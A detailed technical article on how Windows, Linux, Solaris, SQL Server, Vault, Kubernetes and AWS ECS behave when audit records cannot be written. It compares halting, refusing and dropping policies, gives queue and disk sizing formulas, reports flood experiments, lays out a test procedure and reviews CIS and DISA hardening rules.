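| `+ahlt -cnt` | Suspend the thread until there is room | Panic | Where a complete record matters more than availability |
| `+ahlt +cnt` | Drop the record and count it | Panic | Oracle gives no use |

An administrator can easily set `+ahlt +cnt` by accident, because `cnt` is on by default. If they want a strict server and turn on only `ahlt`, the machine panics when it cannot record an event that belongs to no process, but a clerk can still open the payroll files unrecorded. Turning off `cnt` as well prevents this.

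With `-ahlt -cnt`, the machine never halts because of a full queue, and only processes whose actions must be recorded have to wait. If programs are hanging, an administrator can check the `wblk` field in the output of `auditstat`, which counts these waits. The `drop` field counts lost records.

Neither policy takes effect while at least one storage plugin can still accept records. If the local disk is full but the plugin that sends records to another machine still works, the clerks can carry on, but only the other machine has a complete trail.

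If the site audits logins or file deletions, an administrator trying to free space may have to wait too, so it is safer to move old audit files automatically before the disk fills.

### How the Solaris default changed

Sun Microsystems, which developed Solaris before Oracle bought the company, originally made the system suspend all auditable actions by default when every audit disk was full. Oracle's *Preventing Audit Trail Overflow*, from the guide to Sun's early audit module, says the audit daemon then checked repeatedly for space, sleeping between checks. A script called audit_warn put a message on the console and sent an email. A site that preferred losing records to suspending work could set a policy to drop them, or have the script delete or move old files.

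Trusted Solaris, Sun's version for sites with stricter security needs, worked the same way with `ahlt` on. Its edition of Oracle's *Preventing Audit Trail Overflow* warns that a system set to discard records when the queue overflows is not in its evaluated configuration, the one that evaluators approved. Site policy could still permit the loss.

Windows halts the whole machine, whereas Sun's evaluated system suspended the processes that tried to act and panicked only for events not associated with a process. A site could also choose to put a Trusted Solaris machine into single-user mode when its disks filled, but Sun called this insecure.

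A later Sun manual still showed administrators how to turn `cnt` on, so it was presumably off by default. Oracle's *Example—Setting the cnt Policy* warns against the policy where security is paramount, because events can go unrecorded. Confusingly, it also recommends that a "secure site" enable `cnt` in a startup file. By Solaris 11.2, released in 2014, the default was `-ahlt +cnt`, according to Oracle. An administrator who learned auditing on an early release may therefore expect a full disk to stop auditable work when it no longer does.

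macOS inherited both policies along with Sun's record format, but Apple's *AUDIT_CONTROL(5)* recommends `cnt` without `ahlt` and notes that Apple has disabled this audit system since macOS 14.

### SQL Server: failing one operation

A database can refuse an action with an error instead of suspending the clerk's program. In Microsoft's SQL Server, an administrator creates an audit object that specifies where records go and what to do if SQL Server cannot write them there. Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT* lists three values for this setting, ON_FAILURE:

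- CONTINUE, the default, keeps the database working without records. SQL Server keeps trying to write and resumes auditing when the fault clears.
- SHUTDOWN stops the whole database server if it fails to write a record for any reason.
- FAIL_OPERATION makes an action fail if it would produce an audit record, and allows everything else.

Microsoft added FAIL_OPERATION in SQL Server 2012, according to its *Security Enhancements (Database Engine)*. In the 2008 version, administrators could only have the server continue or shut down. *Auditing in SQL Server 2008* (Lee and Rask, 2009) explains that, under the continue setting, the server held records in a memory buffer of about 4 megabytes, enough for at least 170 events. If the buffer filled, for example because the disk had stopped responding, the server blocked any new activity that needed a record. But if the operating system reported an error,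 such as a failed disk write, the server turned the audit off, discarded the records in the buffer and let activity continue unrecorded.

Lee and Rask wrote that shutting down is sometimes necessary, for example to meet the Common Criteria. FAIL_OPERATION also appears to satisfy the Common Criteria's "prevent auditable events" response, with far less disruption.

The disruption depends on how much the administrator audits. SQL Server can audit chosen actions on a single table, and Lee and Rask gave the example of recording every update to a payroll table by the database owner. These statements would audit all reading and changing of such a table and refuse access when SQL Server cannot record it:

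```sql
USE master;
CREATE SERVER AUDIT PayrollAudit
  TO FILE (FILEPATH = 'E:\Audit\')
  WITH (QUEUE_DELAY = 0, ON_FAILURE = FAIL_OPERATION);
ALTER SERVER AUDIT PayrollAudit WITH (STATE = ON);

USE Payroll;
CREATE DATABASE AUDIT SPECIFICATION PayrollAccess
  FOR SERVER AUDIT PayrollAudit
  ADD (SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON dbo.Salaries BY public)
  WITH (STATE = ON);
```

The line that turns the audit on is essential, because SQL Server creates audits in a disabled state. With QUEUE_DELAY at its default of 1,000 milliseconds, the clerk's query can finish while its record waits in memory for up to a second. If the disk fails during that second, the clerk has seen the salaries and the record is probably lost, even with FAIL_OPERATION on. With QUEUE_DELAY at 0, each transaction waits until SQL Server has written its record. Lee and Rask recommended the delay for most situations because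 it is faster, but a payroll table with a few hundred queries a day can do without the extra speed.

Limits on audit files can also affect the outcome. If an administrator sets MAX_ROLLOVER_FILES, SQL Server deletes the oldest file to make room for a new one, so investigators may lose old records. With MAX_FILES instead, any action that needs a record fails once the limit is reached. Microsoft's description of this behavior doesn't mention ON_FAILURE, so an operator who chose CONTINUE to keep the database available would need to check whether those actions still fail. With neither limit, the files can grow until the disk is full.

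An administrator who chooses SHUTDOWN needs a way to restart the server while the fault persists. Lee and Rask described starting it with the `-m` switch, which admits a single user and turns off the shutdown behavior but leaves auditing on. C2 audit mode, an older SQL Server feature, also shuts the server down. Microsoft has described this happening in SQL Server 2016 and 2017 after administrators installed a service pack. The error message suggested checking for a full disk, but the update had apparently caused the problem.

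### What MongoDB's customers asked for

Database auditors have often asked for a shutdown rather than refusal of actions. In *shutdown on Audit failure*, LaForest asked MongoDB's developers for an option to stop the database server automatically if auditing failed. LaForest said many organizations needed this for legal or compliance reasons, and quoted a rule from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes security rules for US military systems. The rule required a database to shut down immediately if auditing failed, unless it had another way to audit.

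DISA reasoned that a database whose auditing fails will either carry on without records or halt completely. This leaves out a third option, refusing only the audited actions, which also prevents unrecorded transactions. SQL Server's FAIL_OPERATION setting does this, but an auditor who followed DISA's rule literally would have had to report a database using it as faulty. MongoDB's developers marked the request as done in version 2.5.5.

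DISA's later wording for SQL Server, which STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces, is more flexible. It calls for a shutdown unless the need for availability outweighs the need for a complete trail. The application's owner makes that decision, with the agreement of the official who accepts the system's risks. When SQL Server shuts down, it should undo any transactions in progress.

### Vault: no answer without a record

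Vault answers a request only if at least one audit device can record it. HashiCorp says that ignoring audit failures would open "an avenue for attack". The rule applies only after an administrator enables the first device. A newly installed Vault has none, so it answers requests without recording them.

With several audit devices, Vault can still answer requests if one device returns an error, but requests hang if a write to any one of them never finishes. HashiCorp considers such a hang unlikely with a local disk and more likely over a network. Although HashiCorp strongly recommends using several devices, adding a network collector as a backup for a local log file could therefore make Vault less reliable.

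HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* describes a full disk blocking Vault, but its sample messages show a write that returned an error rather than hanging. A second log file on a different disk should therefore keep Vault running, though this is worth testing before relying on it. The same page confirms that an operator cannot add a device once Vault has stopped, because Vault cannot process that request either.

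Vault also withholds an answer if its record is too big for the system log, even when the audit device is working. This can happen when someone lists a very large number of certificates. An administrator can set the option `elide_list_responses`, which replaces the list in the record with the number of items.

Vault logs both the request and its response. If it cannot log the response, refusing the request does not undo what Vault may already have done. HashiCorp's sample messages include a failure to log the response to a request for a new certificate. By then, Vault has probably issued the certificate, but the client receives an error. If the client tries again, Vault may issue several certificates that nobody uses.

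Newer versions of Vault let administrators filter which records each audit device receives. HashiCorp warns that using only filtered devices, without a fallback device, can leave gaps in the log. Vault can then answer a request that no device recorded, so a site that relies on Vault to refuse unrecorded requests needs a fallback device.

Some requests never need a record. HashiCorp's list of these includes sealing Vault, which stops it from decrypting its secrets, so an operator can still seal it in an emergency. The list also includes the health check. In *Vault health check for "disk full" situation*, a user of version 1.8.2 reported that the check still returned a normal status when a full audit disk had stopped Vault from working. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, could keep sending requests to such a machine. The user decided to add a test that reads a secret.

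### Kubernetes: three modes

In Kubernetes, people and programs manage a cluster of machines by sending requests to its API server. The API server can write audit events to a log file or send them to a web address, called a webhook. Kubernetes' *Auditing* gives three modes for each:

| Mode | Default for | What happens when recording fails |
|---|---|---|
| `batch` | Webhook | The API server has already answered, and it drops events if its buffer overflows |
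| `blocking` | Log file | The API server waits for the attempt to record, then answers anyway |
| `blocking-strict` | Neither | The API server refuses a request if it cannot record its arrival |

In `blocking` mode, the server waits for the attempt to write an audit record but carries on if the attempt fails. A test in NetApp's copy of the Kubernetes code checks that the default log-file setup uses a component labelled "ignoreErrors". An administrator who wants the server to refuse requests it cannot record has to set `--audit-log-mode=blocking-strict` and, as explained earlier, have an audit policy that records requests when they arrive. In the other modes, the metric `apiserver_audit_error_total` counts the events lost through errors.

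The strict mode can also stop the cluster from managing itself, because the cluster's internal components send requests to the same API server. An administrator can prevent this with rules that exempt routine internal requests from auditing, and therefore from refusal. The sample policy exempts some of them, such as the requests each machine's network component sends to watch for changes.

### When refusal works

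SQL Server, Vault and the Kubernetes API server can refuse a request because each receives it before it takes effect. SQL Server creates its audit record when it checks the user's permission to use a table. It has to make that check whether the user queries the table directly or through a stored procedure, so it can find out that it cannot write the record in time to refuse the request. A tool gateway for an AI agent can also receive requests before they take effect.

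Refusal prevents unrecorded actions only under certain conditions:

- Every route to the data must pass through the component and its audit rules. Someone who copies SQL Server's files from the disk avoids the audit. So does someone who makes a backup of the payroll database, unless the administrator audits backups too.
- The component must store the record before it acts, for the reasons given earlier.
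- The programs that send requests must be able to handle an error. A payroll program that keeps retrying could overload the server, and one that treats an error as an empty answer could produce wrong payslips.
- Someone must be able to repair the log without going through the component.

SQL Server can satisfy the first condition for one table with little effect on everyone else, but Vault satisfies it for almost every request, so a failed log can stop the whole service.

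### When refusal becomes an outage

A permission error can have the same effect as a full disk. HashiCorp's *Performance Replication Error Failed to enable replicated audit backend permission denied* describes two linked Vault clusters. An administrator enabled a new audit log on one, and Vault copied the setting to the other, where it lacked permission to write to the log file. The second cluster could not complete any requests until somebody corrected the permission.

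Vault has also refused requests because of a defect in its own audit code. HashiCorp's *event not processed by enough sink nodes* gives the example of a failed request to renew a lease, the period for which a program may use a credential, such as a password, that Vault has issued. A program that cannot renew its lease may soon lose access to its database, so the defect can disrupt systems that keep no audit trail of their own. HashiCorp fixed it in versions 1.16.10 and 1.17.7.

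Amazon Web Services (AWS) documented a much larger case, although it involved ordinary application logs rather than audit trails. Its ECS service runs programs in isolated packages called containers and can send their logs to another AWS service, CloudWatch Logs. In blocking mode, a program that writes a log message has to wait if the message cannot be sent.

On July 30, 2024, a fault in an internal system disrupted CloudWatch Logs and several other services for nearly seven hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia*, some containers in blocking mode, then the default, froze and could not respond to health checks, while containers in non-blocking mode ran normally. Blocking mode applied to every log message, however trivial. It prevented the loss of logs, but it stopped programs that could otherwise have kept working.

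HashiCorp's hosted service for storing secrets also failed to save new ones during the same incident. HashiCorp (2024) attributed the failure to the CloudWatch problem but did not say whether the service was refusing requests because it could not record them.

On June 25, 2025, AWS changed the default for containers to non-blocking mode, in order to put availability ahead of logging, according to its *LogConfiguration*. Messages wait in a memory buffer, 10 megabytes by default, and ECS loses any that do not fit. AWS's *Amazon ECS adds the ability to set a default log driver blocking* (2025) still describes blocking mode as suitable for business-critical transactions and records that regulations require. A company that relied on the old default for such records could have started losing them without changing anything, so it should set the mode explicitly for each container that writes them.

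## Sizing queues and disks, and testing the failure

Any response to a recording failure does less harm if the failure is rare and anticipated. Two short calculations show how long a server has before its queue overflows or its disk fills, and a test on a spare machine shows whether the server then behaves as configured.

### How long until the queue or the disk is full

A queue fills when records arrive faster than the audit daemon removes them:

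> time until the queue overflows = queue size ÷ (arrival rate − drain rate)

Suppose 20,000 records a second arrive at a Linux audit queue that holds the usual 8,192, and the daemon can store 5,000 a second. The queue grows by 15,000 records a second and overflows after about 0.55 seconds.

The calculation for the disk is simpler:

> time until the disk is full = free space ÷ bytes written per second

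With 10 gigabytes free and 1 megabyte written each second, the disk lasts 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

The two results are connected because the daemon's drain rate also determines how fast the disk fills. A faster daemon would make the queue less likely to overflow but would fill the disk sooner. Bansal and colleagues measured an average of 527 bytes of Linux audit log per system call. If each record in the queue example takes that much space, the daemon writes about 2.6 megabytes a second and fills the 10 gigabytes in about an hour.

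If the system makes processes wait for room in the queue, as Linux does by default, it starts slowing programs down after 0.55 seconds instead of losing records. They slow until they produce only the 5,000 records a second that the daemon can store.

If the system drops records without waiting, the number lost in a burst is the surplus (arrival rate minus drain rate, multiplied by the length of the burst) minus the size of the queue. For the same rates, the share of records lost would be:

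| Length of burst | Queue of 8,192 | Queue of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 55% | None |
| 10 seconds | 71% | 50% |
| 1 minute | 74% | 71% |

Without a queue, the server would lose 75 percent of records, and after a minute of overload even the larger queue reduces that loss only slightly. A server that stays overloaded for that long needs a faster daemon or fewer records.

To use the formulas, an administrator needs the system's actual arrival and drain rates. The arrival rate is the number of records logged in the busiest minute of the week, provided none were lost. To find the drain rate, the administrator runs a load test, raising the load until the queue starts to grow steadily.

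Checking the queue's length from time to time can miss the peaks. Bansal and colleagues checked it every two seconds while testing Ellipsis, their modified version of Linux auditing, and never saw more than 1,000 of its 50,000 places in use. Checking more often changed the behaviour of the program they were testing. They then found that the smallest queue that lost no records had 2,500 places. An administrator can do the same by replaying a normal workload with smaller and smaller queues until records go missing.

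Zhao and colleagues give a similar formula for collectors that empty their buffer at fixed intervals: the buffer must hold at least as much data as can arrive between two emptyings. Their logger, Nitro, could receive about 5.8 megabytes in that time and had a 64-megabyte buffer, but it still lost up to 2.2 percent of its records in the hardest test. The formula holds only if the program reading the buffer clears it completely each time, so even a buffer much larger than the formula requires needs testing.

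### What an alert can and cannot do

To give someone time to act, a low-disk alert should go out when the free space equals the log's write rate multiplied by the time that person needs to respond. If the duty administrator needs two hours and the log grows by 1 megabyte a second, the alert has to go out while 7.2 gigabytes are still free. An alert at 1 gigabyte would leave about 17 minutes.

A fixed percentage is a poor threshold for disk-space alerts. On a 40-gigabyte volume, an alert at 75 percent full leaves 10 gigabytes. That space lasts 2.8 hours at 1 megabyte a second, but only 69 seconds at the rate Sekar and colleagues recorded on their simulated mail server. A monitoring program can instead divide the free space by the growth rate over the last few minutes and send the alert when too few hours remain.

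If a queue overflows in half a second, an alert will arrive only after records have been lost. But when the daemon stops on a quiet server, the queue may take several minutes to fill, so an alert that goes off as soon as the daemon stops is worth having.

The lower disk threshold, at which the server acts by itself, can leave much less space. At 527 bytes per record, three full Linux queues hold roughly 13 megabytes, and the server could record another 60 megabytes while shutting down if the shutdown takes a minute.

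### Deliberate floods

Someone with an ordinary account can also overload the audit system on purpose, because a program that reads a small file over and over can produce a huge number of records. An outsider may be able to do the same through a web page that makes the server do a lot of work for each request.

A flood causes harm under either policy. If the server halts when it cannot record, the attacker has caused an outage, as the National Computer Security Center warned in 1987. If the server drops records, the attacker can break in during the flood, and the records of the break-in will probably be lost. Suspending processes also causes harm, because everyone shares the queue and innocent users have to wait along with the attacker.

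Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*. They ran one copy of a flood program per processor core for 30 seconds. Each copy repeatedly called the system's write function, and they adjusted the rate of calls by mixing in a simple counting step. They tested Linux's own audit system and two widely used tracing tools, Sysdig and LTTng, on virtual and physical machines with 1 to 32 cores.

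Linux Audit lost nearly all its records once the flood reached 1 percent of its top speed. Sysdig lost about a third on a single core and more than 98 percent on 32 cores. The researchers then gave each collector the largest buffer the machines could run without crashing, which was 768 megabytes per core for Sysdig and LTTng and 77,000 messages for Linux Audit. The collectors still lost most of the records at 1.6 million events a second per core. By the queue formula, a 77,000-message queue fills in less than a twentieth of a second at that rate. Enlarging Sysdig's buffer from 8 to 768 megabytes also slowed the programs producing the events by 35 percent.

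They also tested whether an attacker could hide behind heavy traffic. Two websites ran on one server. Twenty simulated visitors kept the first, a social network, busy for three to five minutes. The attacker then used a flaw in the second to run commands on the server and open a connection to control it. The researchers counted an attack as hidden if the collector recorded nothing about that connection. They made 120 attempts against each collector, then repeated the test with a separate processor limit for each site.

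| Collector | Events lost with the largest buffer | Hidden attacks, no limits | Hidden attacks, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | 99% | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Sysdig | 88% | 120 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| LTTng | 52% | 107 of 120 | 107 of 120 |
| NoDrop | None, with its normal buffer | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Processor limits did not help because the busy site stayed within its share. The collector was the overloaded part, and it served both sites.

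To measure the other policy, the researchers modified Sysdig to suspend a process whenever its buffer was full. It then lost nothing, but the quiet site's performance fell by as much as 84 percent, even with 20 percent of the processor reserved for it. Unmodified Sysdig slowed that site by up to 40 percent.

### Making the flooder pay

NoDrop, the researchers' own collector, gives every thread its own buffer. When the buffer is full, the kernel pauses that thread and runs the collector's code inside it, so storing the records uses the thread's own share of processor time. This is a form of suspension, but only the thread that filled its buffer waits.

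NoDrop lost no records in any run. Under the flood, it slowed the web server Nginx by at most 5.1 percent on a single core and at most 0.5 percent on 32 cores, compared with running no collector. Across all of Jiang and colleagues' application tests, running times under NoDrop were on average 6.58 percent longer than on plain Linux and 6.30 percent shorter than under Sysdig. The overhead was much higher on a file-handling benchmark, at between 19 and 31 percent on the four machines for which they list results, even without a flood. Zhao and colleagues later measured NoDrop's overhead at more than ten times that of Nitro, which accepts small losses.

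NoDrop also needs a processor feature that protects the collector's code from the program it runs inside. It keeps the queue from losing events, but the disk then has to hold all of them. A flood of 100,000 events a second at 100 bytes each would fill 10 gigabytes in 17 minutes.

The Linux Audit results seem to contradict the mail-server test by Sekar and colleagues, in which auditd lost nothing. A longer waiting time or the lighter, single-threaded load could explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues ran Ubuntu 18.04, an old release, so a current kernel may behave differently. Administrators should not assume that either result applies to their own servers.

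### Measurements of newer collectors

Recent collectors lose far fewer records, mainly because they handle each one with less processing. eAudit, which Sekar and colleagues published in 2024, uses eBPF, a way of loading small, checked programs into a running Linux kernel. On a 12-core machine, it recorded about 17 million system calls a second without losing any. In the same series of tests, Sysdig lost more than 95 percent of records in the worst case.

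Part of the gain comes from shorter records, which average 17 bytes against 850 for auditd, and the rest comes from batching. Sekar and colleagues calculated that passing records to the logging program one at a time would take 3.7 microseconds each, which limits a collector to about 270,000 records a second. eAudit instead collects 100 records on each core before passing them on, and wakes the logging program once every eight batches. This cuts the time per record to about 0.01 microseconds.

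Other researchers have since tested eAudit. Zhao and colleagues found that it lost up to 4.9 percent of its records with 16 threads. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, found no losses in three workloads, of 50,000 web connections, 50,000 files and 50,000 program launches. The different machines and loads may explain the difference in results.

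Houssel and colleagues also tested four collectors that turn records into a graph of which program touched which file. All four lost between 90 and 100 percent of events in most workloads. SPADE, which gets its records from auditd, lost 91 to 99 percent. CamFlow lost nothing when the test launched programs but about 95 percent when it handled files or network connections. A collector that passes a test with one kind of work may therefore fail with another.

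eAudit rarely loses records, but it fails open when it does. Its kernel programs can only observe system calls, so they cannot refuse or delay an action. A site that has to fail closed would need a separate mechanism to stop work when records are lost.

### Producing fewer records

An administrator can also lower the arrival rate by removing rules nobody needs, such as the one on the payroll server that records every file the backup reads.

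Ellipsis goes further on machines that repeat the same task. The drone autopilot that Bansal and colleagues audited makes nearly the same series of system calls each time its main loop runs. They recorded these series and their normal timing in advance. When a run matches, the kernel writes one record for the whole series; otherwise, it keeps every record. Ellipsis lost no records at any speed from 100 to 400 loops a second and reduced the log by 80 percent over about four minutes. A second version, which writes a single record for several matching runs in a row, reduced it by 93 percent.

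The saving depends on the autopilot behaving normally. An intruder who controls it could make it behave unusually and bring back the full volume of records, so the queue should be much larger than normal running requires, as Bansal and colleagues also advise.

An autopilot cannot wait for the audit system, because a drone falls if it stops adjusting its motors. *System Auditing for Real-Time Systems*, a later paper on Ellipsis, warns that ordinary auditing can break such a system's timing and still leave an incomplete trail.

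Zhao and colleagues tested a variant of Nitro that suits ordinary servers better. It discards a record if the same process has made the same call with the same arguments within the last second. This removed 88 percent of records in stress tests and 50 percent in more typical work. An attacker could probably get around it by using a different file name each time. The payroll trail would also show only one read when a clerk's program had read the same file several times within a second.

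The reduction method has to be fast. Jiang and colleagues put a more elaborate method into the kernel, but it could process only about 2,000 events a second per core. Their flood program easily produced 100,000 a second, so the reduction step blocked the applications.

### Rate limits, reserved capacity and a second store

Limiting each user's actions protects against a flood better than Linux's limit on records per second, which counts everyone's records together. If the daemon can store 5,000 records a second and 200 people use the payroll system, a limit of 20 recorded actions a second per person keeps the total at or below 4,000 records a second, assuming one record per action. The server refuses or delays any actions beyond a person's limit, while everyone else can keep working and have their actions recorded.

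Jiang and colleagues doubt that limits can solve the problem, because the right threshold changes with the workload and an attacker can spread a flood over many processes. Setting limits per account instead of per process deals with the second objection, unless the attacker controls many accounts or the site admits anonymous visitors. Server programs and databases can apply per-account limits more easily than an operating system, since they know which user sent each request.

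Reserving capacity for the most important records helps preserve them when other records overwhelm the system. On the disk, this means giving the audit trail its own volume, so that no other program can fill it. In the queue, a designer could keep the last fifth of the places for logins, program launches and changes of privilege. eAudit takes a related approach, giving each type of system call a weight. A program launch or a change of user identity sends the waiting records on at once, while reads and writes can wait for a full batch. This gets important records out of memory sooner, but a flood of reads could still fill the buffer that all records pass through.

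A second store helps when the disk fills, but if both copies come from the same queue, it doesn't help when that queue overflows. The network can also cause a backlog. *Sealing the Window*, by Mishra and Sekar, describes WinSeal, an extension of eAudit that sends each record to a protected remote server. They found that interruptions of less than a second can make records pile up on the sending machine.

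Mishra and Sekar accept that some losses may be unavoidable at peak load, and design the log to remain usable afterwards. WinSeal gives each record a sequence number and derives the record's cryptographic key from that number. In earlier designs, one lost record made it impossible to verify any later one, so a short flood could have made the rest of the log useless as evidence. With numbered records, an investigator can verify everything on either side of a gap and count the missing records.

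### A test on a disposable machine

The test should run on a virtual machine that nobody depends on, with the same kernel options, audit rules and daemon settings as the real server. The audit trail should have its own small volume, perhaps 1 gigabyte, and the tester needs access to the console. Taking a snapshot first makes it easy to start again.

The tester also needs a known number of auditable actions to compare with the trail. On Linux, they can create numbered files in a watched directory. This rule has to go in before any setting that locks the rules:

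```sh
mkdir /srv/audit-test
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S openat -F dir=/srv/audit-test -k witness
```

From a second machine, the tester then runs a loop that reports each number only after the file exists, so that the list of completed actions survives if the test machine stops:

```sh
ssh testbox 'for i in $(seq 1 10000); do
  true > /srv/audit-test/$i && echo $i; done' > completed.txt
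```

This command, run on the test machine, counts the files that appear in the trail:

```sh
grep -ho 'name="/srv/audit-test/[0-9][0-9]*"' /var/log/audit/audit.log* |
  sort -u | wc -l
```

Houssel and colleagues calculate losses the same way, by subtracting the recorded share of a known number of events from 100 percent. The steps below start from a working system. The tester should use new file numbers each time.

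1. Create 10,000 files at a gentle pace. All 10,000 names should be in the trail, and the kernel's loss counter, which `auditctl -s` shows, should be zero. If names are missing here, the rules or the queue are already inadequate.

2. Fill the audit volume with large dummy files, a little at a time, while the loop runs slowly. The warning email should reach the person who would be on duty, with enough time left to act. At the lower threshold, a server set to fail closed should stop creating files. The tester should confirm this from `completed.txt` and the console, not from the daemon's log messages. A server set to fail open should keep creating files and raise an alarm that recording has stopped.

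3. Restore the snapshot and kill the audit daemon. If the service manager restarts it, that is a good result, but the tester should turn this off to see what happens otherwise. On a Linux server that is set to panic and started with `audit=1`, the panic should come after about 8,192 records, or 82 seconds at 100 records a second. If the tester restarts the daemon before then, every missing name should appear in the trail. Pausing the daemon instead of killing it is a separate test, in which the panic may take up to about 24,600 records. On a server that fails open, the tester should time how long each file takes to create. A delay of a minute means that the waiting time is too long.

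4. Restore the snapshot again and run one copy of the loop per core from several ordinary accounts, each with its own range of numbers. Meanwhile, somebody should work normally from another account. If the server fails closed, programs should wait or the machine should stop when it first loses a record. If it fails open, the other person should be able to keep working, and an alert should report the losses. The rate at which trouble starts should be well above that of the busiest production hour.

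5. Compare the completed files with the trail after each failure. The loss counter will not match the number of missing names exactly, because one file creation produces several records. It should never be zero when names are missing, since that would mean the server loses records silently. After a halt, which resets the counter, the tester has to rely on the list from the second machine. The missing names should be no more than the queues could have held at the time. If there are more, the server let actions continue without records before it stopped.

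6. Recover the machine using only the written instructions, preferably with someone who has not done it before. An ordinary user should be able to log in afterwards, the failure settings should still be in force, and step 1 should succeed again. If the machine halts again while starting because the disk is still full, the instructions need a way to free space from outside the system.

The same approach works on other operating systems with different tools. On Windows, the tester can lower the security log's maximum size to fill it quickly, then try to log on with an ordinary account after the restart. On Solaris, the tester can compare the counters in `auditstat` before and after the load. The test is worth repeating after every update to the kernel or the audit software, and whenever somebody adds an audit rule that could match a busy program.

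## Why operators so often chose availability

Windows, Linux and Solaris all keep running by default when they cannot write an audit record, so operators who never change the settings get availability. Two widely used sets of hardening guides recommend stopping in some cases but allow exceptions. Operators have good reasons to keep running after an accidental failure, but much weaker ones when an intruder may have caused it.

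### The defaults

| System | Default setting | What happens when the system cannot record an action |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | CrashOnAuditFail at 0 | The action goes ahead without a record |
| Linux kernel | Failure flag at 1 | If the queue is full, the process waits up to 60 seconds. The action then goes ahead and the kernel logs a message |
| Solaris 11 | `-ahlt +cnt` | The action goes ahead and Solaris counts the lost record |

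Most server software also keeps running when it cannot write audit records. SQL Server continues without records, and neither of Kubernetes's default modes refuses a request. Vault is an exception, but only after an administrator has enabled an audit device. Solaris and Amazon's container service used to make programs wait by default, but both later switched to losing records.

The manufacturer chooses the default, and it becomes the operator's choice on every machine where nobody changes it. It is unknown how many operators considered the question and agreed with the default.

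### CIS: off on Windows, on for high-security Linux

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, publishes benchmarks that list recommended settings for each product. Its benchmarks for Windows Server 2008 R2 (reproduced by Tenable) and Windows 7 recommend leaving the audit shutdown off. The Windows 7 benchmark lists the impact as "None - this is the default behavior", so an administrator who follows it keeps the default setting. Newer releases have their own benchmarks, which may differ.

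The Windows 7 entry warns that critical evidence may be missing after an incident if there are no records, but also that an attacker could flood the log to force a shutdown if the halt is on. It doesn't explain why the second risk should outweigh the first. A longer Windows entry in Tenable's collection adds that an abrupt stop could irreparably damage the system or its data. Much of that entry repeats Microsoft's warning, including the backup operator example, so it is not independent support for Microsoft's view.

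For Linux, CIS recommends the opposite at Level 2, its stricter tier. Tenable's *Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* requires the audit daemon to halt the machine or switch it to single-user mode when disk space runs low. CIS reasons that, in high-security settings, detecting unauthorized access matters more than keeping the system available.

Another edition of the rule, also in Tenable's collection, requires a halt or single-user mode when the disk is full but allows a warning in the system log for a disk error. A payroll server could therefore follow the rule and still let clerks work unrecorded after its audit disk failed. Neither edition covers the kernel's failure flag, so a server that meets both can also lose records when its queue overflows.

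The difference in level explains part of the contrast between Windows and Linux, and the way each system stops may explain some of the rest. The Linux audit daemon requests a normal shutdown, which gives programs a chance to save their work, and it can do so while there is still room for more records. Windows stops abruptly after it has failed to write a record. A halt therefore does less damage on Linux and protects more of the trail, although CIS does not give this as its reason.

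### DISA: shut down, with exceptions

DISA, the agency behind the US military's security rules, starts from a shutdown. Its general requirement for operating systems, in Stigaview's *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure*, allows an exception where availability is an "overriding concern". In that case DISA approves two other responses:

1. If storage has run out, the system continues to generate records where possible, overwriting the oldest. It restarts the audit service automatically if necessary.
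2. If the system cannot reach the central server that collects its records, it queues them locally until the connection returns or somebody retrieves them. The operator should then synchronize the two sets.

Under both responses, the system keeps writing new records, whereas Windows, Linux and Solaris by default let work continue without them. DISA's exception is therefore stricter than it seems, but neither response handles a burst of records that overflows a queue.

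DISA turns the general requirement into a separate guide for each product, called a Security Technical Implementation Guide. These guides are inconsistent with one another.

| Guide | Date | What DISA requires | Accepted alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 8 | 2013 | Halt off | None |
| Windows 7 | 2014 | Halt off | None |
| Windows 2003 domain controllers | 2015 | Halt on | Documented procedures for noticing that logging has stopped |
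| Windows Server 2012 | 2015 | Halt on | Availability is an overriding concern |
| Windows Server 2025 | First release | No rule on halting | Does not apply |
| SQL Server 2016 | 2025 | Shut down the database server | Documents give availability precedence |
| Solaris 11 | 2026 | `ahlt` on, `cnt` off | Availability is an overriding concern |
| macOS 15 | Older release | `ahlt` on | None given |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 | Older release | Halt when the disk is full | Single-user mode, or a logged warning if documents give availability precedence |
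| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | 2026 | Kernel failure flag at 2 | Documents make availability an overriding concern |

DISA set different rules for Windows workstations and servers. STIG Viewer's *The system must not halt when the security event log has reached* (2013) reproduces the Windows 8 rule, which forbade halting when the log was full because that could create a denial of service on a workstation. STIG Viewer's *System halts once an event log has reached its maximum size* (2014) gives the same instruction for Windows 7. According to STIG Viewer (2015), the Windows 2003 rule required all servers to halt unless the site could prove that it would notice promptly when a machine stopped writing to its logs. All three rules are numbered V-1091, so a compliance report that lists only the number does not show which setting the machine needed.

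STIG Viewer's *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure* (2015) still required the halt on Windows Server 2012 unless availability took priority. The Windows Server 2025 rules listed on Stigaview do not include this requirement, so an administrator who says DISA requires the halt on a new Windows server is relying on an old guide. The 2025 rules instead require networked machines to copy their audit records elsewhere in real time and stand-alone machines to do so weekly, and the security log must be able to hold at least 192 megabytes.

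DISA still calls for halting elsewhere. In STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must take appropriate action when a critical audit processing failure* (2026), a server fails the check unless its audit rules file sets the kernel's failure flag to panic or its documentation states that availability is an overriding concern. The check covers only the file, so an administrator should also run `auditctl -s`, which shows the value in force. The same guide is more lenient about a disk that is 95 percent full. STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must take action when allocated audit record storage volume reaches* (2026) calls for single-user mode at that point, but a site can pass without it by showing that administrators and security officers get real-time alerts.

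The Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 rule favours availability more than DISA's general requirement permits. According to Tenable's *RHEL 9 audit system must take appropriate action*, a site that has documented its preference for availability may set the full-disk action to "syslog". The daemon then writes a warning and loses new records while the disk stays full. The setting "rotate" would delete the oldest records and continue, as the general requirement specifies, so it is the better choice for a site that needs the exception.

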